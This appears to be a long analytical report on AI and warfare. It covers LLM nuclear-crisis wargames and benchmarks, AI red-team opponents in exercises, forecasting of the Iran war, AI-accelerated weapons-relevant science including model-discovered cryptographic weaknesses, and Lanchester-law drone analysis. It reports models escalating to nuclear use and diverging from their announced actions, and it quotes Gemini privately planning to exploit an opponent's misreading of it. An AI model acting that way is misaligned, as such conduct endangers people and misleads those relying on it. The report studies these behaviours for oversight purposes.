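The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, based on the work of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The lowest eight were concessions, from complete surrender up to a symbolic gesture. The ninth was a return to pre-crisis positions, and the next 11 were kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure. The top ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. The models read a description of each step but did not see the number the software used to rank it.

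Any nuclear action carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that escalated it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the matches.

At least one side made nuclear threats in every match. In 95% of matches, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which begins with a limited strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

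| Model | Matches in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Matches in which it threatened cities or went further | Matches in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Actions that matched its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both by accident | 75% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

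### Why escalation was so common

The 95% figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. It covers every step from the first limited strike up, including two that are only threats against cities. Accidents may also have turned some threats into strikes.

Moves at or above the level of tactical use occurred in a much smaller share of individual choices than of matches. Payne lists 28 such moves after which the match continued. Even if both sides had also made one on the last turn of every match, the total would be 70 of 658 choices, or about 11%.

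The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and a large enough lead won the match. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths. Conceding would usually have meant losing ground for no benefit. Some of the scenario texts also encouraged escalation. One told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Another acknowledged the taboo on nuclear weapons but said that "all options must be considered".

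Different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't fully explain their behavior. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, a match between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, neither side went beyond the lowest nuclear step in 40 turns. These are single matches, but they suggest that the choice of model can matter a great deal in a crisis.

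### Deadlines and deception

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a scenario had a deadline. In open-ended matches, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four matches against other models. In matches capped at 12 to 20 turns, it typically reached a level close to a final nuclear warning, and it won six of eight. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat". Claude escalated to similar levels in both settings but won all six of its open-ended matches against other models and only two of six with a deadline.

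The deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, such as an expected first strike or the overthrow of the government. But Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, which supports the view that the deadline mattered. A government that tests a model on calm, open-ended problems may therefore learn little about what the model would advise in the last hours of an ultimatum.

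The models also differed in how closely their actions matched their announcements. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the middle and high levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases. Gemini was unreliable at every level. GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced, and when it didn't, it more often fell short of the announcement than exceeded it.

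These gaps are weaker evidence of deception than they seem because, according to the paper's appendix, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had acted. An announcement could therefore mislead the opponent only about later turns. The models' private reasoning is clearer evidence. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains.

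### One decision at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI (2026) found more restraint when they asked models about single decisions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model.

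GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and the tournament. Some of the apparent difference arises because the test's rate is per answer and the tournament's is per match. An average tournament match involved about 31 choices. If each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half the matches would include it. A real crisis also involves many decisions, so a rate that looks low for one question can still be dangerous.

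The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which could partly reflect real differences in policy. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of these choices by at most about 8 percentage points.

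It is hard to tell whether newer models are more cautious, because researchers have changed the games as well as the models. To find out, they would need to run the same game with each new generation. Results can also differ within a generation. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test, found that the countries' names affected Claude Sonnet 5.5's decisions but did not find the same pattern in Opus 5.5. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed rivals, and concludes that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation.

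### An AI Russia in the Arctic

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested whether a model could play a believable opponent for human officials. The model played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The model, which the institute calls "off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0", was an older one without extended reasoning. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reported the results in June.

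In the five-turn game, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, spread staged video of the boarding and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic, but they thought the AI was too calm and orderly. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took a wildly disproportionate step, and its plans never suffered from corruption, poor communication or supply problems. Some participants felt it would have increased the pressure whatever NATO did. It also made factual errors. It cited a maritime treaty to justify a safety zone that the treaty does not provide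 for, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, and it offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell there.

The prompt probably caused some of the AI's caution in the Arctic game, since it penalised actions that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. The AI made no nuclear threats in that game, whereas they appeared in every match of the tournament, where escalation won territory. The models and crises also differed, but the contrast fits the idea that a game's incentives strongly affect the result.

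The experts' approval is limited evidence of realism because they knew they were judging a machine, as the War College examiners did, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

### Comparing newer models with students

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options as groups of graduate students in four simulated crises, including one about tensions between the United States and China involving Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% of the time in the second.

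Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17 to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models' decisions predicted the students' about as well as chance. This low agreement doesn't show that the models made worse decisions, because nobody knows which choices were right and the students were not experienced officials.

A model's peaceful language is a poor predictor of what it will recommend. The models mostly justified their actions in terms of stability and cooperation and seldom reasoned about an adversary, but both they and the students chose harsher actions in the second round.

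### Forecasting the Iran war

The Iran war allowed researchers to test models on a real conflict that was missing from their training data. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. At each one, they gave five models only the news published up to then and asked what would happen next. The 42 questions in all included whether Iran might try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

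The models did better on economics than on politics. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.79 on energy and trade and 0.67 on both political signals and the spread of the war to other countries. Before the bombing began, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the American build-up was so large it had trapped President Trump. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and treated the build-up mainly as a way to gain leverage.

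The overall average of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks, since answering 50% to every question would score 0.50. The scoring method also rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who correctly believes an event has a 70% chance would score 0.58 on average by answering 70%, but 0.70 by answering 100%.

The models underestimated how long the war would last. On 6 March, Claude predicted a formal framework for ending it within 6 to 12 weeks, and Gemini predicted that fighting would stop within three to six months. Iran was still striking American forces in late November. GPT-5.4's long-term forecast of a frozen conflict was vaguer but closer to what happened. A government that relied on the shorter estimates could have ordered too few replacement missiles.

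### From the game to a real war

A single match can prove that a behaviour is possible. The tournament shows that a model can be restrained in one setting and use nuclear weapons in another, which is useful to know before giving it any role in a crisis. Matches can't establish how often a model would behave this way in a war, however many are run, because the rate depends on the rules, the prompt and the options offered. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of models in simplified conflicts, does not claim that the models behave as leaders or states do.

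The models may also recognise that they are playing a game. In the tournament they saw turn numbers and a territory score. One leader was a young, Harvard-educated president and the other a premier who had risen from humble origins, which strongly suggests Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne replies that models copying the Cold War would have managed escalation more carefully. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that the models were copying history. But they could still have treated nuclear war as a way to win points, whereas leaders in a real crisis know that they and their families could die.

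There is no public evidence that any state lets a model decide on nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. Scale AI also opposes letting AI make such decisions in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). A leader may still read a summary or choose from options drafted by a model. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin warn that AI could flood leaders with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation.

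A leader with ten minutes to decide might see only one answer and not know that the same model would have given a different one a moment later. Staff could reduce this risk by asking the question several times, with the options in a different order, and reporting any disagreement. This would not catch errors that the model makes every time. How much a model's advice changes people's decisions is largely untested, and Jensen and colleagues recommend future research on it.

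### Training staff and testing plans

Simulated crises can also help a state defend itself. Human experts who can play a foreign government convincingly are scarce and expensive, while a model can play the same crisis every day. Officers could practise against it until they are used to deciding with incomplete information. In the Arctic game, some participants said the speed of the AI's replies put them under constant pressure.

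The AI also exposed disagreements within NATO. After it combined a UN protest with staged video, some of the attachés wanted to keep acting firmly, while others called for restraint because they feared losing the argument in public. An alliance that discovers such a split in an exercise can agree on a response before a real opponent exploits it. China could look for similar splits among the United States, Japan and Australia in a crisis over Taiwan.

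The results are most useful when they reveal a weakness that people can check. If a simulated enemy defeats a plan by closing one port, logistics officers can work out whether losing that port would really be so serious. Planners can conclude much less when a plan succeeds. A plan that assumes Russia will avoid sudden escalation would have done well against the AI in the Arctic game but might fail against the real Russian government. Organisers could run the same plan against several models, instructing some to be cautious and others reckless.

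Matlin (2026), in *Position*, is more sceptical and argues that open-ended wargames that use language models should not inform plans or policy without a safety case that others can audit. In some of these games, a model decides both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If it wrongly decides that a blockade makes the enemy surrender, officers may learn to trust blockades. Matlin thinks such games are currently best used to find faults in the models. Exercises for training people carry less risk if human umpires decide the results and correct factual errors. In the Arctic game, a human supervisor checked the AI's moves for obvious mistakes, but the false treaty claim still reached the players.

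## Scientific and technical work with military value

A new sensor or a broken code can affect every later battle plan. Reasoning models now solve research-level problems in mathematics and physics, and in 2026 they found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. There is much less evidence that they speed up work on materials, sensors or batteries, which researchers have to build and test.

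### Four possible advances

Pruet and colleagues give four examples of scientific advances that could upset the military balance. They draw all four from active fields of research in which they expect at least some progress over the next few decades. The table shows what each advance could do for an attacker and a defender.

| Field | Possible advance | For an attacker | For a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
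| Stealth materials | Coatings that absorb radar and infrared | Aircraft and ships get closer before the enemy sees them | Launchers and patrol ships near the coast survive longer |
| Undersea sensing | Sensors that find submarines without using sound | Hunting the enemy's missile submarines | Tracking submarines that approach a port or convoy |
| Code-breaking | New ways to defeat encryption | Reading the enemy's orders, or forging them | Finding weak codes in one's own systems and replacing them |
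| Energy storage | Batteries that hold more energy for their weight | Drones reach targets further away | Drones and sensors keep watch for longer |

The next disruption may come from a field that nobody has listed. Pruet and colleagues point out that quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI all came as surprises.

### A century of progress in ten years

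In the paper's best-known example, which concerns submarines, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. Ten years of research would then produce a hundred years of progress, so in 2040 navies would have the sensors otherwise expected in 2130. The U.S. Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. According to the paper, before the last one first deploys, sensing would be fifty years ahead of the level expected when that boat retires, which implies that it would retire in about 2080.

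The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the factor of ten, which the paper presents as a hypothetical, not a measurement. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller factors.

| Speed of research from 2030 | Sensors available in 2040 | Arrival of the sensors expected in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Those of 2130 | 2035 |
| 3 times | Those of 2060 | About 2047 |
| 2 times | Those of 2050 | 2055 |
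| 1.2 times | Those of 2042 | About 2072 |

Even if progress were only twice as fast, the last Columbia-class boats would still have about 25 years to serve in 2055, when they would face sensors otherwise expected in 2080. The Navy therefore has reason to worry about a far smaller acceleration than the one in the example.

Years of scientific progress are a poor measure of how much easier submarines become to find. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A magnetic sensor ten times as sensitive would therefore detect the hull only about 2.2 times as far away, and detecting it ten times as far away would take a thousandfold improvement. A better sensor would also pick up the ocean's magnetic noise. Submarine designers would benefit from faster research too, and could use it to reduce the hull's magnetic disturbance.

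Pruet and colleagues give some evidence that AI could improve the magnetic detection of submarines. Researchers have long used AI to separate faint magnetic signals from noise and to combine different kinds of signal. Generative AI has also shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea. When the paper came out in February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. A breakthrough would matter because the United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on hidden submarines to deter a nuclear attack.

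### Physics problems that take an expert a day

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what models can do in physics. It contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many branches of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four, so that the original answer would not help. The models could search the web and write their own programs, but got no hints.

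OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of $2.33. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46. The graders marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong until they found mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Astra still answered 46 without web access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the physics literature. That would be useful to a weapons laboratory, whose most sensitive computers are not connected to the internet.

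These were what the paper calls "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. Half of them concern subjects such as quantum field theory, black holes and particle physics, which have no close connection to weapons. Chandra and colleagues also say that AI agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They think this is because calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question of it and turned that question into something that can be calculated. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a related, easier problem when the first proves too hard, though they haven't measured this.

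The one problem that no model solved gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, the reverse of the other problems. Experimental scientists do something similar when they look for the law behind their readings, so the failure is interesting, but a single problem with slightly tricky wording is weak evidence.

Progress in mathematics has been faster. AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how water and air flow. But engineers designing quieter hulls solve those equations approximately on computers, and a proof about exact solutions doesn't make this easier.

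### The Chinese models in the same tests

Of the two Chinese open-weight models that also took the physics test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 27 problems and GLM 5.3 answered 21. The difference almost disappears on ordinary university questions. *Physics* (2025), a collection of such questions with results updated to include models from 2026, reports 90.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.2% for the same DeepSeek model. A government that judged its rival's models by exam questions would badly underestimate how far they lag in research.

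Part of the gap on research problems comes from the choice of models. DeepSeek's Flash version is a smaller, cheaper model, and Google's own small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 34. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model, was not tested. Chandra and colleagues ran each model through the full set once, so a difference of a few problems may be luck, but the gap between 49 and 27 is not. They expect that a physicist who checked the output and asked for corrections could raise the weaker models' scores substantially. A Chinese laboratory with good physicists may therefore lose less by using a weaker model than these scores suggest.

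### Codes in use and codes that stay safe

Code-breaking is the only one of the four fields in which a discovery can be used without manufacturing anything. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that an enemy may be tapping. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and anyone who finds a quick method can use it as soon as they have enough computers. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break the older kinds of public-key cryptography. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematical problems.

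AI models produced results of both kinds in late 2026, and press coverage often confused them. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on results that an internal version of Claude had found about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One paper describes a new way to attack these standards with a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms) even against the lowest security level.

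This result concerns encryption already in use, since ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare. But it gives attackers no practical way to break it. A panel of cryptographers who saw the papers early found no new way for ordinary computers to break such encryption. They expect researchers to improve the quantum attack but don't know whether it could ever become usable.

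The second result is more serious and much more secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had led each company to discover weaknesses in cryptography that internet users rely on. Because the underlying mathematics is at fault, a software update to the same system can't remove them. The companies did not name an algorithm, but they said that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. On 7 December, the *New York Times* reported that the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures web browsing, messaging and banking. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI reproduced the finding in November.

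US government announcements on 2 December seemed to conflict about the danger. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. One possible explanation is that an attack takes a huge amount of computing for each key, so no criminal would use it on a bank customer, but a state might use it on an admiral. The NSA wrote its warning for the people who run national security systems, as EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports, and they have to plan for attacks by states.

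### Who gains from a broken code

Defenders already have a remedy in post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to it by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Armed forces will take longer to switch, as they do with software repairs. The cryptographers' panel also advised organisations to combine encryption methods built on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't expose everything.

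Changing the encryption does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it once the breakthroughs mature. Suppose a navy sent a plan in 2026 that must stay secret until 2036, and it changes its encryption in 2027. If an enemy recorded the message and learns to break the old encryption in 2030, it can read the plan six years too early. China has similar reasons to worry about what the United States has recorded.

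As with a secret software flaw, the American government had to choose between keeping the weakness secret and disclosing it, and it decided to warn everybody. The warning protects American networks, but Chinese officials can also read it and replace the same algorithms. The joint statement says that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, but these safeguards will not restrain a state that runs its own model.

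### Frontier models in national laboratories

American government laboratories have had reasoning models almost since the first ones appeared. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories can also use. These three laboratories are responsible for designing American nuclear weapons, though most of their scientists also do other work. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) describes cooperation with the government, the national laboratories and universities, and suggests that frontier AI could help "compress decades of scientific progress into years".

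The government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to bring together the laboratories' computers, data and AI, aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. That is a fifth of the acceleration in the submarine example, and the government has yet to show that it can achieve it. Public announcements contain a lot about access and ambitions but little about results, and the laboratories would keep the most important military results secret.

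China's effort looks similar from outside. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 put science and technology first among the fields where it wants AI to spread. A month earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published the weights of Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. Neither the plan nor the release shows how much AI speeds up research, and the American announcements don't either.

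China may have an advantage in electricity, which data centres and laboratories both need. In a submission to the White House science office, OpenAI wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. OpenAI was arguing for more American infrastructure, which its own business needs. The difference is still very large, even though much of the Chinese total is solar and wind power that doesn't run all the time.

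### Experiments, trials and factories

A model can suggest a new stealth coating in an afternoon. Engineers then have to make a sample, measure how it reflects radar, test whether it survives years of salt, rain and heat, produce it by the tonne, and apply it to aircraft that squadrons also need to fly. A sensor for detecting submarines has to be tested at sea, in different waters and seasons, against a submarine whose crew is trying to hide.

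A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, shows how much these steps limit the whole. If a model speeds up a share *p* of a project's time by a factor *s*, the project as a whole runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Take a sensor project that needs four years of theory, calculation and design and six years of prototypes, sea trials and production. If a model does the desk work ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 years instead of ten, which is about 1.6 times as fast. If the desk work took no time at all, the project would still need six years. To finish in one year, as the submarine example requires, the navy would also have to get rid of five of the six years of building and testing.

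Models could also shorten the time spent on building and testing, mainly by helping scientists avoid experiments that fail. If better predictions halved that time, the same project would take 3.4 years, nearly three times as fast as before. Good judgement about what to test would then save more time than fast calculation, but Chandra and colleagues found that models were weak at it.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 researchers in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. The researchers reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck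 in AI for Science*, that close to a third of those in physical sciences and engineering, the fields nearest to weapons, named experiments or data collection as their main constraint.

Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would let a scientist do about 1.2 times as much work, the figure used in the last row of the table on submarine sensors. The real gain is probably smaller. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The scientists surveyed came from online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, and people are not very good at estimating how much time they have saved. The survey describes the models of mid-2026, and later ones may save more.

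About half the scientists said AI encouraged them towards safer, more incremental projects. A weapons programme with the same tendency would steadily improve existing sensors and coatings but might miss the discovery that makes them obsolete. Gamble also reports that Codreanu's team did not examine the quality of the ideas in the backlog, so a thousand untested coatings may contain one excellent material or none.

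Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. Automated laboratories could help, but James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are expensive and can so far handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

In an OpenAI survey, 97.6% of 250 researchers expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field that would otherwise take ten years. The survey measured expectations, not actual acceleration (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). The same study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), also examined how 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's requests.

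If production requires factories, the country that makes a discovery may also not be the one that benefits. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. If an American model found a better battery design and it leaked or appeared in a journal, Chinese companies might put it into drones first. Cheap equipment also reaches the front faster than expensive equipment. In Ukraine, both armies have changed their drones within weeks of seeing what failed.

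Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country could make an important discovery inside a data centre without a rival noticing. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, told them that the most important thing was to be first to turn AI into real advances, and spoke of a country that "goes quiet" while it does so. A country could hide a discovery in code-breaking this way. The public learned of the 2026 weaknesses only because the government and the companies chose to announce them. Sensors and aircraft are harder to hide because satellites can photograph test ranges and shipyards, so the slow steps of testing and building give a rival some warning as well as some time.

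### Finding secrets without stealing them

Governments classify some knowledge to protect it, but others can still discover a law of physics or a mathematical method independently. Pruet and colleagues call such knowledge "technological secrets" and distinguish it from "social secrets", such as what ministers said about a war plan. Their example is public-key cryptography, which Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered and kept private for years, until academics worked it out independently and published it. Pruet and colleagues argue that a capable enough model could make many such discoveries and, without theft or spying, expose facts that protect the balance of power.

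The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 are the best evidence for this claim. They had always been there, and two companies reached them separately within months of each other. This doesn't prove that a third group, in China or elsewhere, will find them as quickly. If the newspaper account is right, OpenAI reproduced the result after Anthropic had it. A researcher who has heard that a weakness exists knows where to look, and the public warnings of December gave every other laboratory the same sort of hint. It is also unknown whether any intelligence agency had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use.

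Mathematics is the easiest field in which to rediscover secrets, because a model can check its own answers, which it can't do in most military technology. A model might combine published papers into ten plausible accounts of how a rival's secret coating works, but only experiments would show which is right. Some secrets consist of measurements collected over decades of tests, which nobody can deduce from general principles. A model's guesses would be most useful to a state that already has laboratories to test them, so peer powers gain more from rediscovery than small groups do.

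Uncovering social secrets depends more on inference from scattered evidence. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, warned Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces through patterns in how they operate. A model might predict where a unit will go next by combining shipping data, job advertisements and local news, even if no single source reveals it. Defenders can run the same search on themselves and change the habits that give them away, but they can't change a fact of nature to protect a secret that rests on it.

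The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years and some weapons information indefinitely. Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI shortens those periods. Researchers could get a first estimate by training a model only on texts from before a harmless discovery, such as public-key cryptography, and counting how often it reaches the discovery unaided. Agencies could privately run a similar test on their own secrets, and would have good reason not to publish the result.

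## Formal analyses of how AI could change warfare between peers

Nobody can run a whole war as an experiment, so some researchers make an assumption about AI and use simple models to work out what would follow. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and six co-authors at RAND, 2026) divides warfare into four contests and offers a preliminary verdict on each. It concludes that American forces should look for uses of AI that support large numbers, deception, delegated command and resistance to hacking.

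According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the RAND team asked what would happen if human brainpower no longer limited military operations. Current models have not reached that point, and those tested in war games in early 2026 were bad at working out what a hidden enemy was doing. The assumption is still useful because it shows which limits better thinking can't remove, such as missing information or a shortage of aircraft.

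The four verdicts depend on different kinds of AI.

| Contest | RAND's verdict | Technology it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and quality | Many cheap weapons can beat a few excellent ones | Cheap autonomous weapons with narrow AI |
| Hiding and finding | Deception can keep the battlefield confusing | Decoys, and models that coordinate them |
| Central and dispersed command | The present mixture survives | Reasoning models at headquarters and in the field |
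| Cyber attack and defence | Defence can gain as software improves | Reasoning models that write and check code |

### Lanchester's square law

The argument about numbers relies on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Suppose Blue has B aircraft, each of which can destroy b enemy aircraft an hour, and Red has R aircraft, each of which can destroy r. Red then loses bB aircraft an hour and Blue loses rR. It follows from these two rates that

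bB² − rR²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, Blue still has aircraft when Red has none. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

A force outnumbered three to one needs nine times the quality to fight to a draw. The RAND team's example is the Me 262, a German jet fighter of 1945 that was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. ScienceBlog reports that the team considers this about the largest quality advantage any side could get against a sophisticated peer, though one aircraft is weak evidence for a general limit.

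If a fighter costs *c* times as much as a drone, equal budgets buy *c* drones for every fighter, and the fighter has to be more than *c*² times as effective to win. The RAND team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft like the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. On equal budgets, the J-20 would therefore have to be more than 22 times as effective. If it were only nine times as effective, 300 drones could hold 100 J-20s to a draw at about 64% of the J-20s' cost.

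Part of the saving comes from leaving out the pilot, who needs years of training, a cockpit and an ejection seat. An air force could also store drones for years and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles. But stored drones can go out of date quickly. A drone stored since 2023 would have lacked two later advances from the war in Ukraine. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), by a data scientist and a strategist at the National Security Agency, describes how Ukraine got around Russian jamming in 2024 with drones that lock on to a patch of the camera image. Russia regained an advantage in 2025 by controlling its drones through fibre-optic cables.

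### When the square law fails

The law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft and that the whole force takes part. If the battle breaks up into duels, strength is quality multiplied by number, and a fighter that costs *c* times as much only has to be more than *c* times as effective to be the better purchase.

ScienceBlog's main example blurs this difference. In it, 300 fighters that can each kill nine enemies for every loss are beaten by 950 drones. At that ratio, the fighters would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 of their own. The drones win if "nine" instead means that each fighter destroys enemies nine times as fast as each drone does. The table shows how much this assumption affects the outcome.

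| Battle (each fighter has nine times a drone's quality) | Square law | Separate duels |
|---|---|---|
| 300 fighters against 950 drones | Drones win, with about 304 left | Fighters win, with about 194 left |
| 100 fighters against 470 drones, for the same money | Drones win, with about 362 left | Fighters win, with about 48 left |
| 100 fighters against 235 drones, because half never arrive | Fighters win, with about 62 left | Fighters win, with about 74 left |

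The last row is important for a war in the Pacific, where cheap drones may lack the range to reach the battle and jamming can stop many of them at once. Narrow AI already helps drones cope with jamming. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites a finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes remained imprecise. Raising the share from 15% to 75% gets five times as many drones to their targets without buying more drones. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 each.

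The case for large numbers of drones depends little on reasoning models. Steckler notes that reasoning models on board a drone take far longer to decide than a battle allows. The image-locking method has existed since the 1970s in more expensive weapons, and every drone in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot. Reasoning models could still help engineers design drones and write their software.

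Alongside Lanchester's laws, the U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* lists the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, which model missile battles by treating fire as arriving in bursts. If a group of ships can shoot down 20 missiles at once, a salvo of 20 does nothing and a salvo of 30 gets ten through. Sinking the enemy's ships before they fire makes their number irrelevant, so finding the enemy first can matter more than quantity or quality.

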